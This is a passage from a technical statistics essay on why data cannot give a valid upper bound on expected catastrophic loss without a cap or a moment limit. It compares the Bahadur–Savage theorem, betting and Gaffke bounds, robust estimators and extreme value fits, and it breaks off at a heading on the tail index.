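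The 99% quantile is continuous under a different condition, which is that the exceedance curve of $F$ has no flat stretch at a height of 1%. If two distribution functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the 99% quantile of one lies between the quantiles of the other at levels $0.99-\varepsilon$ and $0.99+\varepsilon$. The 99% quantile of $G$ therefore lies between the 98.95% and 99.05% quantiles of $F$, which are close together unless the curve has a flat stretch near that height. For example, if exactly 1% of incidents kill 900 people and the rest kill nobody, the 99% quantile is zero, but the slightest increase in the probability of the deadly incidents moves it to 900.

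Continuity does little to keep very extreme quantiles stable. The 99.96% quantile of $G$ is 8 billion deaths, because the new outcome has a probability of 0.05%, which is more than the 0.04% beyond that level. A record of 200 incidents is too short to estimate either such a quantile or the mean without a model.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this discontinuity into a theorem about all possible statistical methods. It applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

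- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- For every real number $m$, some distribution in the class has mean $m$.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the class also belongs to the class.

The class of all distributions with a finite variance meets these conditions. So does the class of distributions with finite moments of every order, meaning that the averages of $|X|$, $X^2$, $|X|^3$ and so on are all finite.

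According to the theorem, the highest and lowest expected values that any bounded quantity computed from the sample can have under distributions with mean $m$ (strictly, the supremum and infimum) do not depend on $m$. Even an analyst who knows that the mean is either zero or a million therefore has no method that reliably tells the two apart. Collecting data until the answer seems clear does not help, because the theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue.

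Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the consequences for tests, confidence sets and estimators. If a test rejects a zero mean at most 5% of the time when the mean is zero, whatever the distribution, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is not zero. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Similarly, a confidence set that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution must also contain any other number at least 95% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, conclude that the expected length of such a set is infinite.

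The opposite approach, insisting on a finite interval, loses the whole guarantee. An interval's coverage level is the lowest probability, over all the distributions in the class, that it contains the true mean. Romano and Wolf (2000) explain in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that this level is zero if the interval is certain to be bounded under even one distribution in the class.

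An analyst can always report an average, but the theorem shows that the same data cannot provide an upper bound on the estimator's expected error that holds with any guaranteed probability, however low. This is true for the absolute error, the squared error and other measures that grow without limit. Chen notes that the same argument rules out upper bounds on the variance, the difference between the mean and the median, and the largest possible value.

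### A proof for nonnegative losses

The theorem does not apply directly to deaths or damages, because its second condition fails when losses cannot have a negative mean. Its result about upper bounds still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the theorem by mixing in a small probability of an extreme value, and the same construction works for nonnegative losses.

Let $U$ be a rule that computes an upper bound from $n$ independent losses. Suppose $U$ is valid, meaning that for every distribution of nonnegative losses with a finite mean, $U$ is at least that mean with probability 95% or more. Let $F$ be any such distribution and $B$ any number, such as a million deaths. We want to know how often $U$ falls below $B$ when the data come from $F$.

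Contaminate $F$ with a loss of $L = B/\varepsilon$ that has probability $\varepsilon$, and call the result $G$. The mean of $G$ is at least $\varepsilon L = B$. If $U$ is below $B$, it is therefore below the mean of $G$, and validity allows this at most 5% of the time under $G$:

$$P_G(U < B) \le 0.05.$$

With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, a sample from $G$ contains no contaminated losses and is simply a sample from $F$. Hence

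$$P_G(U < B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n\, P_F(U < B).$$

Together, these inequalities give

$$P_F(U < B) \le \frac{0.05}{(1-\varepsilon)^n}.$$

The left side does not involve $\varepsilon$, which we can make as small as we like, so $P_F(U < B)$ is at most 5%. Because $B$ was arbitrary, the probability that $U$ is finite is also at most 5%. Any valid upper bound is therefore infinite at least 95% of the time, under every distribution and for every $n$. The same proof works for a longer record with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

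The valid rules for setting an upper limit on the expected loss are useless. An analyst could ignore the data, roll a twenty-sided die, and report a limit of zero if it lands on one and infinity otherwise. This limit is too low at most 5% of the time, and no rule that meets that standard gives a finite limit more often.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a similar proof that uses only two possible losses. To apply it to a record of 200 incidents that all killed nobody, suppose an analyst's rule gives an upper bound of one million deaths on the expected loss per incident. If each incident kills nobody with probability 0.99947 and 2 billion people otherwise, the expected loss is over a million deaths. But 90% of 200-incident records contain no deaths, and the rule's bound is too low for all of them. Any other finite bound fails in the same way.

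A cap on losses puts a finite upper bound on the expected loss, but that bound isn't necessarily low enough to be useful. The proofs can be criticized for relying on absurdly large losses. *You can't estimate the mean*, a 2022 blog post by ekernf01, illustrates the theorem with a value of $10^{85}$ that has a probability of 0.001%, then asks whether anyone has ever measured a quantity for which they would accept any result, however large. The theorem doesn't apply to deaths, because they can't exceed the world's population. But the example of 8 billion deaths is within that limit and still adds 4 million deaths to the mean.

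### Why a valid lower bound exists

Suppose that 180 of the 200 incidents killed nobody and the other 20 killed 500 people each, so the average is 50 deaths. The uniform band from the previous section applies in both directions. With 95% confidence, the true exceedance curve is never more than 8.65 percentage points below the observed one. The observed curve is at 10% up to 500 deaths, so the true curve is at least 1.35% over that range, and the area under it is at least $0.0135 \times 500$, or 6.7 deaths. This is a lower bound on the expected loss because losses beyond those recorded can only add to the area.

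The upper edge of the band caps the area to the left of 1,000 deaths at about 137. The edge never falls to the right of 1,000, so the area beneath it there is infinite. The record therefore puts both an upper and a lower bound on the limited expected loss, but only a lower bound, zero, on the tail contribution.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes this kind of asymmetry for other quantities, such as the number of peaks in a density. A finite sample can support the claim that a density has at least three peaks, but never the claim that it has at most three, because an extra peak may be too small to detect. Donoho takes a set of distributions that contains the true one with 95% confidence and finds the lowest value of the quantity in that set. This method is informative for quantities that are roughly lower semicontinuous, since small changes to the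 distribution cannot lower them much. Applying it to the mean, with the uniform band as the set, gives the lower bound of 6.7 deaths.

Other methods give higher lower bounds. An analyst who had fixed a threshold of 499 deaths in advance could use the Clopper–Pearson method, which puts the probability that an incident exceeds it at 6.7% or more. Each such incident kills at least 500 people, so the expected loss is at least 34 deaths.

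Kaplan (1987), in *A Method of One-Sided Nonparametric Inference for the Mean*, found a way to avoid choosing a threshold, using a martingale (the capital of a gambler in a fair game) and Markov's inequality. One version of the idea works as follows. To test whether the expected loss could be $m$ or less, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction $t$ of it on each incident. A loss of $X$ multiplies the capital by

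$$1 - t + t\,\frac{X}{m}.$$

If the expected loss is at most $m$, the average factor is at most 1, and so is the gambler's expected final capital. Since the capital cannot be negative, the probability that it ends at 20 or more is at most one in twenty. We can therefore reject every mean up to $m$ at the 5% level if the final capital is 20 or more.

With a stake of 5% and $m = 20$ deaths, a capital of 1 grows to about 690 over the record above. The capital falls below 20 only when $m$ is above 28 deaths, so the lower bound is 28. The method assumes nothing about the largest loss, the variance or the shape of the tail.

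The test's result depends on the stake, and Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that an analyst can validly choose the best stake after seeing the data. Zhu and Duchi (2026) prove the conjecture in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, as do Ming, Shen and Wang in independent work from the same year. The conjecture is not obvious, because the highest capital over all stakes can have an expected value above 1. Zhu and Duchi also extend the Clopper–Pearson test to nonnegative losses of any size. They show that an analyst can keep the smaller of the two tests' p-values without losing the guarantee, although reporting the better of two results usually raises the error rate.

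The gambling argument also shows why there is no corresponding upper bound. To test whether the expected loss could be $m$ or more, the gambler would have to bet on small losses, with a factor of

$$1 + t - t\,\frac{X}{m}.$$

For any stake, this factor becomes negative when $X$ is large enough. Markov's inequality requires capital that is never negative, so the argument fails unless the gambler knows a cap on the loss and keeps the stake small enough that a loss at the cap would not make the capital negative.

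A valid lower bound can be far below the true expected loss. In the severe version of the earlier example, the expected loss is 15,000 deaths. A record of 200 incidents with no catastrophe and 20 incidents of 50 deaths each gives a lower bound of about 3 deaths. Adding one catastrophe to the record raises the average loss to about 15,000 deaths, but with a stake of 0.5% the lower bound rises only to about 290, because a single event is weak evidence of how often such events happen.

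Zhu and Duchi determine what valid tests can detect in large samples by measuring the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution and the nearest one with a mean of $m$ or less. If this distance is much smaller than $1/n$, no valid test detects the high mean more often than it raises a false alarm. The distribution with 8 billion deaths is at most 0.0005 from the original distribution by this measure, which is a tenth of $1/n$ for $n = 200$. Data can therefore show that expected harm is large only if the outcomes responsible for it are common enough to appear in the record.

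### The law of large numbers and the t-interval

By the law of large numbers, the average observed loss approaches the expected loss as incidents accumulate. This holds for every distribution with a finite mean, including the contaminated ones. The law is consistent with the theorem because it fixes the distribution first and then lets the number of incidents grow. The number needed for a given accuracy depends on the distribution, and no single number is enough for all of them. If a loss of 8 billion deaths has a probability of 0.0005 per incident, the standard error of the average falls to 10% of the mean only after about 200,000 incidents. An analyst with 200 incidents has a fixed sample size and an unknown distribution, so the law gives no guarantee about the error.

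The usual t-interval relies on a similar limit. It extends from the sample average by a multiple of the standard error, which is the sample's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For the record with 20 incidents of 500 deaths, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 68 deaths. Suppose the true distribution has a 10% chance of 500 deaths, contaminated with the 0.0005 chance of 8 billion. The expected loss is then about 4 million deaths. The t-interval reaches that value only if the record includes an incident with 8 billion deaths, which happens 9.5% of the time. The interval's coverage for this distribution does approach the nominal 95% as $n$ grows, but at 200 incidents it is below 10%.

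A method is pointwise valid if its error rate approaches 5% for each distribution separately as the sample grows, and uniformly valid if, beyond some sample size, its error rate is close to 5% for all distributions at once. For any given sample size, the lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* construct a distribution for which the t-test fails. Each observation equals $p$ with probability $1-p$ and $-(1-p)$ with probability $p$, so the mean is exactly zero. If $p$ is small enough, all $n$ observations almost certainly equal $p$. The sample then has a positive average and no variation, so the t-test rejects the true mean of zero at every significance level. With $n = 200$ and $p = 0.00005$, this happens 99% of the time.

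Romano (2004) states in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* that the t-test has size one at every sample size in most nonparametric models. The size is the highest probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, so a test with a nominal 5% error rate can reject a true hypothesis nearly all the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the error of an average by repeatedly resampling the data, does no better. Romano and Wolf consider losses that are usually 0 and rarely 1. When all the recorded losses are 0, every resample is also all 0s, and the bootstrap interval is the single point 0.

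The impossibility theorem applies only when losses have no known cap. If losses are known to lie between 0 and 1, valid finite intervals exist, and Romano and Wolf construct one that is as short as the t-interval in large samples. The t-interval itself still has a coverage level of zero in this case, because the normal approximation can be poor for a skewed distribution.

A finite variance does not help either, unless the analyst knows a limit on it. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, distinguish between estimating a mean and knowing how accurate the estimate is. For distributions with a finite variance $\sigma^2$, there are estimators whose error is at most a constant times

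$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, and they work without knowledge of $\sigma$. But turning this formula into an interval requires a value for $\sigma$, and rare large losses can make $\sigma$ far larger than the sample suggests.

Hammouda and colleagues measure the difficulty with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which indicates how much of the variance comes from observations of moderate size. The best possible interval is as long as it would be if the sample contained only $n\alpha$ observations. To compute it, an analyst has to assume a lower limit on $\alpha$, because they cannot get one from the data. For any fixed distribution, $\alpha$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the result agrees with the central limit theorem.

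Their proof compares two mixtures that share a common component and differ in a rare one. The rare component has a weight of $\log(1/\delta)/n$, which is 1.5% for 200 observations and 95% confidence. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has about a 5% chance of containing no draws from the rare component. When that happens, the two mixtures produce identical data, although their means differ. The authors argue that such distributions occur in practice, for example in insurance portfolios with very rare catastrophic claims.

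The t-test is uniformly valid over some smaller classes of distributions, such as those that share a bound on a suitably scaled moment of order higher than two. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses moment restrictions to construct intervals that are valid at every sample size and exact in the limit. Anyone who uses such an interval has to justify the restriction on grounds other than the record.

### Robustness

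Robust statistics studies the same discontinuity as a property of estimators. In *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, Hampel (1971) calls an estimator robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, whatever the sample size. Hampel measures both changes with the Prokhorov distance, which is small when one can turn the first distribution into the second by moving a small share of the probability any distance and the rest only a short distance. Distributions converge in this distance exactly when they converge in distribution, and Hampel proves that quantities that are continuous under it have robust estimators.

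The sample mean is not robust. A sample of 10,000 incidents has a more than 99% chance of including the outcome with 8 billion deaths, which raises the average by at least 800,000 deaths, even though the two distributions are only 0.0005 apart. The sample median is robust if the exceedance curve has no flat stretch at a height of one half. Peter Huber's version of the definition requires the estimates to stay close only in sufficiently large samples, but the sample mean fails that version too. *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals* (2012) adopts Huber's version and extends it to dependent observations.

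Hampel also introduced the breakdown point, roughly the share of the data that must be corrupted before an estimate can become arbitrarily bad. One false entry among 200 can move the average by any amount, and the average's breakdown point shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is about one half.

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) uses the same distance and traces the impossibility theorem to the fact that distributions with one mean closely approximate distributions with any other mean. If some distributions near the true one have arbitrarily large means, no finite sample can rule those distributions out.

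Huber's contamination model has the same form as the opening example, $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, but a different purpose. In Huber's model, $P$ generates the genuine observations, $Q$ generates errors such as misplaced decimal points, and the analyst wants only the mean of $P$. Even this is hard if $\varepsilon$ is unknown. Hammouda and colleagues cite Luo and Gao's result that, when $P$ is normal with known variance, the length of the shortest valid interval shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. At that rate, increasing $n$ from 200 to 40,000 shortens the interval by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 14 for an ordinary interval. If the variance is also unknown, no finite interval is valid.

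An analyst of catastrophes wants the mean of the whole mixture, because the rare outcome is a real event. Discarding extreme losses or using the median gives a stable estimate, but of a different quantity. In the earlier example, the median loss is zero deaths in both the mild and the severe version. Designers of financial risk measures face the same choice between a stable estimate and one that fully counts extreme losses.

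## Which assumptions put a limit on the expected loss, and how low is it?

If no incident can kill more than $M$ people, the exceedance curve is zero beyond $M$. We call $M$ the cap. The curve never rises, so between the threshold and the cap it is nowhere higher than at the threshold:

$$\int_K^\infty S(x)\,dx = \int_K^M S(x)\,dx \le S(K)\,(M-K).$$

Given the running record, $S(K)$ is at most 1.487% with 95% confidence, so the tail contribution is at most 1.487% of $M-K$ with the same confidence.

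| Cap (deaths) | Upper bound on the tail contribution (deaths per incident) | Catastrophe-free incidents needed to lower it to 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 134 | 2,700 |
| 1 million | 14,900 | 300,000 |
| 8 billion | 119 million | 2.4 billion |

The worst case behind these figures is a distribution in which every catastrophe kills exactly $M$ people. The severe version of the earlier example is such a distribution, with a cap of 2,999,000 deaths. The formula gives 44,600 deaths, about three times the true tail contribution of 14,990, because it uses a probability of 1.487%, about three times the true 0.5%.

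The expected number of deaths must be finite, because no incident can kill more people than are alive. But with the world's population as the cap, the record is consistent with any tail contribution between zero and 119 million deaths per incident. At ten incidents a year, the upper bound is more than a billion deaths a year, and lowering it to 10 deaths per incident would take 240 million years of records without a catastrophe. The bound is proportional to the cap and roughly inversely proportional to the number of incidents, so a cap a thousand times higher needs a record about a thousand times longer to give the same bound.

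### Hoeffding's and Anderson's bounds

The table leaves out losses below the threshold. To bound the whole expected loss, we use the record from the previous section in which 180 incidents killed nobody and 20 killed 500 people each, an average of 50 deaths per incident.

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) adds a margin to the average that depends only on the cap and the number of incidents. With 95% confidence,

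$$E(X) \le \bar X + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For 200 incidents, the margin is 8.65% of $M$. The inequality allows for the largest variance possible under the cap, $M^2/4$, which occurs when a loss is equally likely to be 0 or $M$. Most losses in an incident record are far below the cap, so their variance is usually much smaller and the margin is much wider than necessary.

Anderson (1969) took the area under the upper edge of the uniform band, out to $M$, as an upper bound on the expected loss. The band's margin of 8.65 percentage points, over a length of $M$, adds 8.65% of $M$ to the average, the same margin as Hoeffding's. Anderson's bound can be lower only because the edge is capped at 1, which removes some area at sizes that nearly all the recorded losses exceed. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) notes that Anderson's bound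 is never worse than Hoeffding's. In our record only a tenth of the incidents did any harm, so the edge never reaches 1 and the two bounds are equal. With $M$ = 10,000, both are 915 deaths.

Phan and colleagues constructed a bound that is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. The empirical Bernstein bound, another improvement on Hoeffding's, replaces most of the worst-case variance with the observed variance. In Maurer and Pontil's version (2009), the bound still adds 4.33% of $M$ when the observed variance is zero.

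### Betting with a cap

The gambler of the previous section could not bet on small losses, because one huge loss would have made the capital negative. A cap removes this obstacle. To test whether the expected loss could be $m$ or more, the gambler can multiply the capital by

$$\frac{M-X}{M-m}$$

after each incident. This factor is never negative, and if the expected loss is at least $m$, its average is at most 1. An incident without deaths multiplies the capital by $M/(M-m)$. After 200 such incidents, the capital reaches 20 if $m$ is 1.487% of $M$ or more, so the gambler can rule out every expected loss from there up.

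No valid rule gives a tighter upper bound for a record with no deaths. If losses could only be 0 or $M$, such a rule would improve on the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same record, which is impossible.

The factor above corresponds to the largest stake the cap permits. With that stake, a single loss equal to the cap wipes out the capital, so the upper bound is $M$ itself. Practical betting intervals, such as those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024), base each stake on the losses seen so far. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, derive the stakes from an idealized experiment with normally distributed data. Each stake depends on how likely the gambler still is to reach the target by the last observation. In large samples their interval is as narrow as the usual normal one, unlike earlier betting intervals.

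Betting intervals require only that each incident has the same expected loss given everything that came before it. The incidents need not be independent, so the spread of losses may change with the history. The record of 40 groups of five identical outcomes does not meet this condition, because once the first loss in a group is known, so are the other four.

### Gaffke's bound

A method that does need independence gives the narrowest intervals among several established ones. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, explain it through the exceedance curve. The heights of the curve at the 200 recorded losses are unknown, but for a continuous distribution they behave like 200 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted by size. Each draw of 200 such numbers assigns a probability to every gap between neighbouring losses. The method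 moves all the probability in a gap to the higher of the two losses, and all the probability beyond the largest recorded loss to the cap. Learned-Miller and Thomas call the result the conservative completion because it has the highest mean of any distribution that fits the drawn numbers. The upper bound is the 95% quantile of the means from many draws.

If every recorded loss is zero, the bound depends only on the probability moved to the cap $M$. That probability exceeds 1.487% in one of every twenty draws, so the bound is again 1.487% of $M$. When all losses are either 0 or $M$, the method gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

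Norbert Gaffke had proposed an equivalent test in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid. Learned-Miller and Thomas, unaware of his work, arrived at the interval and also conjectured that it was valid. Vlassis and Thomas proved this in 2026. According to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), no valid bound that ranks samples in the same order is better than Gaffke's for any sample. The limiting cases are distributions with at most two possible losses, like the simplest catastrophe model. The paper also states that the bound applies to the average over all incidents only if the incidents have the same expected loss or satisfy some further condition.

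These are the upper bounds for 200 incidents at 95% confidence:

| Method | No deaths in any incident | 20 incidents with 500 deaths each, $M$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 8.65% of $M$ | 915 deaths |
| Anderson | 8.65% of $M$ | 915 deaths |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.33% of $M$ | 511 deaths |
| Betting with the largest stake | 1.49% of $M$ | 199 deaths |
| Gaffke | 1.49% of $M$ | 199 deaths |

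The limit on the expected loss depends far more on the assumed cap than on the choice of method. Replacing Hoeffding's bound with Gaffke's lowers the limit by a factor of about five. Raising the cap from 10,000 deaths to a million raises Gaffke's bound for the second record from 199 deaths to about 14,900, a factor of 75.

For data spread more evenly over their range, the differences between methods are smaller. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared two-sided 95% intervals for observations that can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculated their exact coverage for 3,321 distributions. With 30 observations, the average width was 0.268 for Gaffke's interval, 0.323 for a betting interval, 0.426 for Anderson's, 0.470 for Hoeffding's and 0.847 for the empirical Bernstein interval. Student's t-interval was slightly narrower than Gaffke's, at 0.251, but for one distribution it contained the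 true mean only 31% of the time.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, show that the method can be improved. For two observations, they construct a valid test that is never worse than Gaffke's and sometimes better. Their improvement for larger samples applies only in exceptional cases, and they do not obtain a generally tighter interval.

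### Efficiency in large samples

In the limit of large samples, a guarantee for every distribution under the cap does not require a wider interval than the normal one, whose half-width is $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. Romano and Wolf first prove that no interval with this guarantee can have a half-width that reliably stays below that value. The proof tilts the true distribution slightly toward larger or smaller losses. This shifts the mean by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which is too little for a sample of size $n$ to detect reliably, so a valid interval must be wide enough to cover the shifted means too.

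Anderson's interval does not meet this standard. For losses spread evenly between zero and the cap, it is 2.4 times as wide as an efficient interval and needs 5.76 times as much data to match it. Romano and Wolf use the uniform band only to identify plausible distributions. For each distribution in the band, they work out how far a sample average can stray from the mean, and take the largest of these errors as the margin. They make the confidence level slightly stricter to allow for the chance that the band misses the true distribution. As the sample grows, the band narrows around the true distribution and the margin approaches the one given by the normal approximation.

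The version of Romano and Wolf's interval that can be calculated exactly is much too wide at ordinary sample sizes, so they tested an approximation by simulation. One test used a loss that equals the cap with probability 5% and is otherwise zero. With 30 observations, a standard bootstrap interval contained the true mean 76% of the time and another version only 42%, although both had a nominal level of 95%. Their approximate interval contained it every time, with an average width of 0.22 times the cap, compared with 0.32 for Anderson's.

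Ming and colleagues prove that the width of Gaffke's interval also approaches the normal width as the number of incidents grows. How many incidents this takes depends on the cap. For the record with 20 incidents of 500 deaths, the normal margin is 17 deaths, while the allowance for unseen losses at a cap of 10,000 is 149. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the allowance shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$. If later incidents followed the same pattern, the two would be equal after about 15,000 incidents. With a cap of 8 billion, this would take more than 9 quadrillion incidents.

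### Limits on a higher moment

Someone unwilling to name a largest possible loss could assume a limit on a higher moment instead, such as the mean of the squared losses. Suppose that the root-mean-square loss, $\sqrt{E(X^2)}$, is at most $B$. The tail contribution is no larger than the average of $X$ over incidents above the threshold, with all others counted as zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

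$$E\big(X\,\mathbf 1_{X>K}\big) \le \sqrt{E(X^2)}\,\sqrt{S(K)} \le B\sqrt{S(K)}.$$

The square root of 1.487% is 12.2%, so the running record limits the tail contribution to 12.2% of $B$. That is 122 deaths if $B$ is 1,000 and 122,000 if $B$ is a million. The assumption alone limits the expected loss to $B$, so 200 incidents without a catastrophe lower the limit by a factor of only eight. A record four times as long would halve this bound, whereas the bound that assumes a cap would fall to a quarter.

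In the severe version of the example, the root-mean-square loss is about 212,000 deaths. An analyst who knew this would get a bound of 25,900 deaths on the expected loss, compared with 44,600 from the cap.

Limits on still higher moments give smaller multiples. If the average of $X^q$ is at most $B^q$, the bound is $B \cdot S(K)^{1-1/q}$, which is 6.0% of $B$ for $q = 3$ and 4.3% for $q = 4$. As $q$ grows, the multiple approaches 1.487% and $B$ becomes a cap on $X$ itself.

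A moment limit forces the exceedance curve down at large losses, since $S(x)$ cannot exceed $B^2/x^2$. With $B$ = 10,000, the curve can stay at 1.487% out to about 82,000 deaths but has to fall beyond that. Gollini and Rougier (2018), in *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses*, use inequalities of this kind to bound the probability that an insurer's yearly losses exceed its capital. They calculate the moments from a table of 32,060 possible hurricanes in the United States, each with an annual rate and an expected loss, so the moments are only as reliable as the table.

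### Median of means and Catoni's estimator

The ordinary average is a poor estimator when losses have a finite variance but a heavy tail, because one extreme loss can move it far from the true mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, its error exceeds $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 200 incidents, this gives a margin of $0.32\,\sigma$ at 95% confidence, but $2.24\,\sigma$ at 99.9%.

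The median-of-means estimator splits the record into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. Nine groups of 22 use 198 of the 200 incidents. Each group's average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{22}$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the true mean by more than two of these standard deviations with probability at most one in four. The median can miss by more than that only if at least five of the nine averages do, which has a probability of at most 4.9%. For higher confidence, an analyst can use more and smaller groups, such as 33 groups of six for 99.9% confidence.

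Catoni's estimator, published in 2012, keeps the losses in one group but reduces the influence of extreme ones. It is the value $\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(a(X_i-\theta)\big) = 0, \qquad \psi(u) = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\ln\!\left(1+|u|+\tfrac{u^2}{2}\right).$$

For small deviations, $\psi(u)$ is close to $u$, so the estimator behaves like the average. For large deviations, $\psi(u)$ grows only logarithmically. The scale $a$ depends on the required confidence and on an upper limit for $\sigma$ that the analyst has to know. The table gives the two-sided margins for 200 incidents.

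| Estimator | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with Chebyshev's inequality | $0.32\,\sigma$ | $2.24\,\sigma$ |
| Median of means | $0.43\,\sigma$ | $0.82\,\sigma$ |
| Catoni | $0.20\,\sigma$ | $0.29\,\sigma$ |

These guarantees require a finite variance for both estimators. If only a moment of order $1+r$ is finite, with $r$ between 0 and 1, the median of means still converges, but its error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $n^{-r/(1+r)}$. Calculating the median of means does not require $\sigma$, but calculating its margin does.

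Neither estimator can recover catastrophes that are missing from the record, and the median of means is little affected by those in it. In the severe version, 200 incidents contain one catastrophe on average. A single catastrophe changes the mean of only one of the nine groups, so the median stays near 5 deaths, although the expected loss is 15,000. The guarantee still holds because $\sigma$ is about 212,000 deaths, which makes the margin at 95% confidence about 90,000. An analyst who estimated $\sigma$ from a record without a catastrophe would get a margin of a few deaths, and the resulting interval would not contain the true expected loss.

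With a limit on a moment of order higher than two, an interval can also adapt to the observed variance. In *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026) use such a limit to construct intervals that are valid at every sample size and whose width approaches that of the normal interval as the number of observations grows. They also cover sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are about as light as those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation $s$. In their experiments with 1,000 observations, the interval was 77% as wide as the classical Chernoff interval when the true standard deviation was half of $s$, and 63% as wide when it was a quarter of $s$.

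In short records, the margin still depends mainly on the assumed number $s$. Even for 200 incidents that all caused the same loss, the simplest formula of Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada gives a margin of 14% of $s$, compared with 19% for the Chernoff interval. A sub-Gaussian tail is a strong assumption for catastrophes in any case.

### Where a cap or a moment limit comes from

The record cannot confirm either assumption. Its largest loss shows only that the cap is at least that high. The mean of the squared losses is also an expected value without a known upper limit, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. In the record with 20 incidents of 500 deaths each, the observed root-mean-square loss is 158 deaths. A 0.0005 chance per incident of 8 billion deaths would raise the true value to 179 million, yet 90% of 200-incident records would include no such incident.

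The limit on the loss has to come from knowledge of how the harm arises. A contract can set it exactly. Gollini and Rougier note that an insurer's loss from an event cannot exceed the maximum insured loss. They criticize the common practice of modelling such losses with a beta distribution scaled to end at that maximum, because a beta distribution gives the maximum itself zero probability. Under a real contract, every event that would otherwise cost the insurer more costs it exactly the maximum, so the maximum has positive probability. However, the contract limits only what the insurer pays, and someone else bears the excess.

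For deaths, the cap could be the number of people within reach of the hazard, such as the residents of the valley below a dam. For explosions and chemical releases, an engineer can calculate the largest affected area from the energy or material stored on site. These calculations depend on a model of the mechanism. Castle Bravo's designers predicted a yield of at most 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, so a cap based on their prediction would have been too low by almost half.

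Small errors of this kind can invalidate the bound. Suppose an analyst assumes a cap of 10,000 deaths, but each incident actually has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people. This adds 99 deaths to the expected loss, not much less than the 134 that the cap allowed for the entire tail. There is a 98% chance that 200 incidents would not reveal the mistake.

Knowing the exposed population can also weaken the bound on the probability. If 190 of the 200 incidents happened at sites with fewer than 1,000 people nearby, those 190 could not have become catastrophes, so their clean record is not evidence about larger sites. The remaining ten support an upper bound of 25.9% on the probability of a catastrophe at a larger site. For a site with 10,000 people nearby, the limit on the tail contribution is then about 2,330 deaths per incident instead of 134.

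## Does fitting a model to the largest losses solve the problem?

An analyst can assume that the exceedance curve keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded loss, instead of assuming a cap. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare large values, supplies the candidate shapes. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build sea dykes. The analyst fits a curve to only the losses above a threshold, then extends it to losses larger than any recorded.

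The running record has no losses above 1,000 deaths, so we fit the model to losses above a lower threshold, $u$. In the examples below, $u$ is 100 deaths, and 20 of the 200 incidents exceed it.

### Why excesses take a common form

For a loss above $u$, the excess is $X-u$. Suppose that as $u$ rises, the distribution of the excesses settles into a fixed shape, apart from changes of scale. Raising the threshold further must then preserve that shape. The generalised Pareto distributions have this property. Their excesses satisfy

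$$P(X-u > w \mid X>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If we raise the threshold by $v$, the corresponding probability is

$$\left(\frac{1+\xi (v+w)/\sigma}{1+\xi v/\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} = \left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma+\xi v}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma+\xi v$, but $\xi$ stays the same. In the 1970s, Pickands and, independently, Balkema and de Haan proved that the excesses approach this form for a large class of distributions.

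If $\xi$ is negative, losses have a finite maximum. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve. If $\xi$ is positive, the curve eventually falls as a power of the loss, with tail index $\alpha = 1/\xi$.

The theorem holds in the limit and does not specify how high the threshold must be. If losses above 100 deaths follow a power law exactly, except for the earlier 0.0005 chance of 8 billion deaths, the fit to 20 exceedances will probably look excellent and still omit 4 million expected deaths per incident. The finite estimates below, like those based on a cap, therefore depend on an assumption that the analyst cannot check against the record.

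### The tail index and the mean

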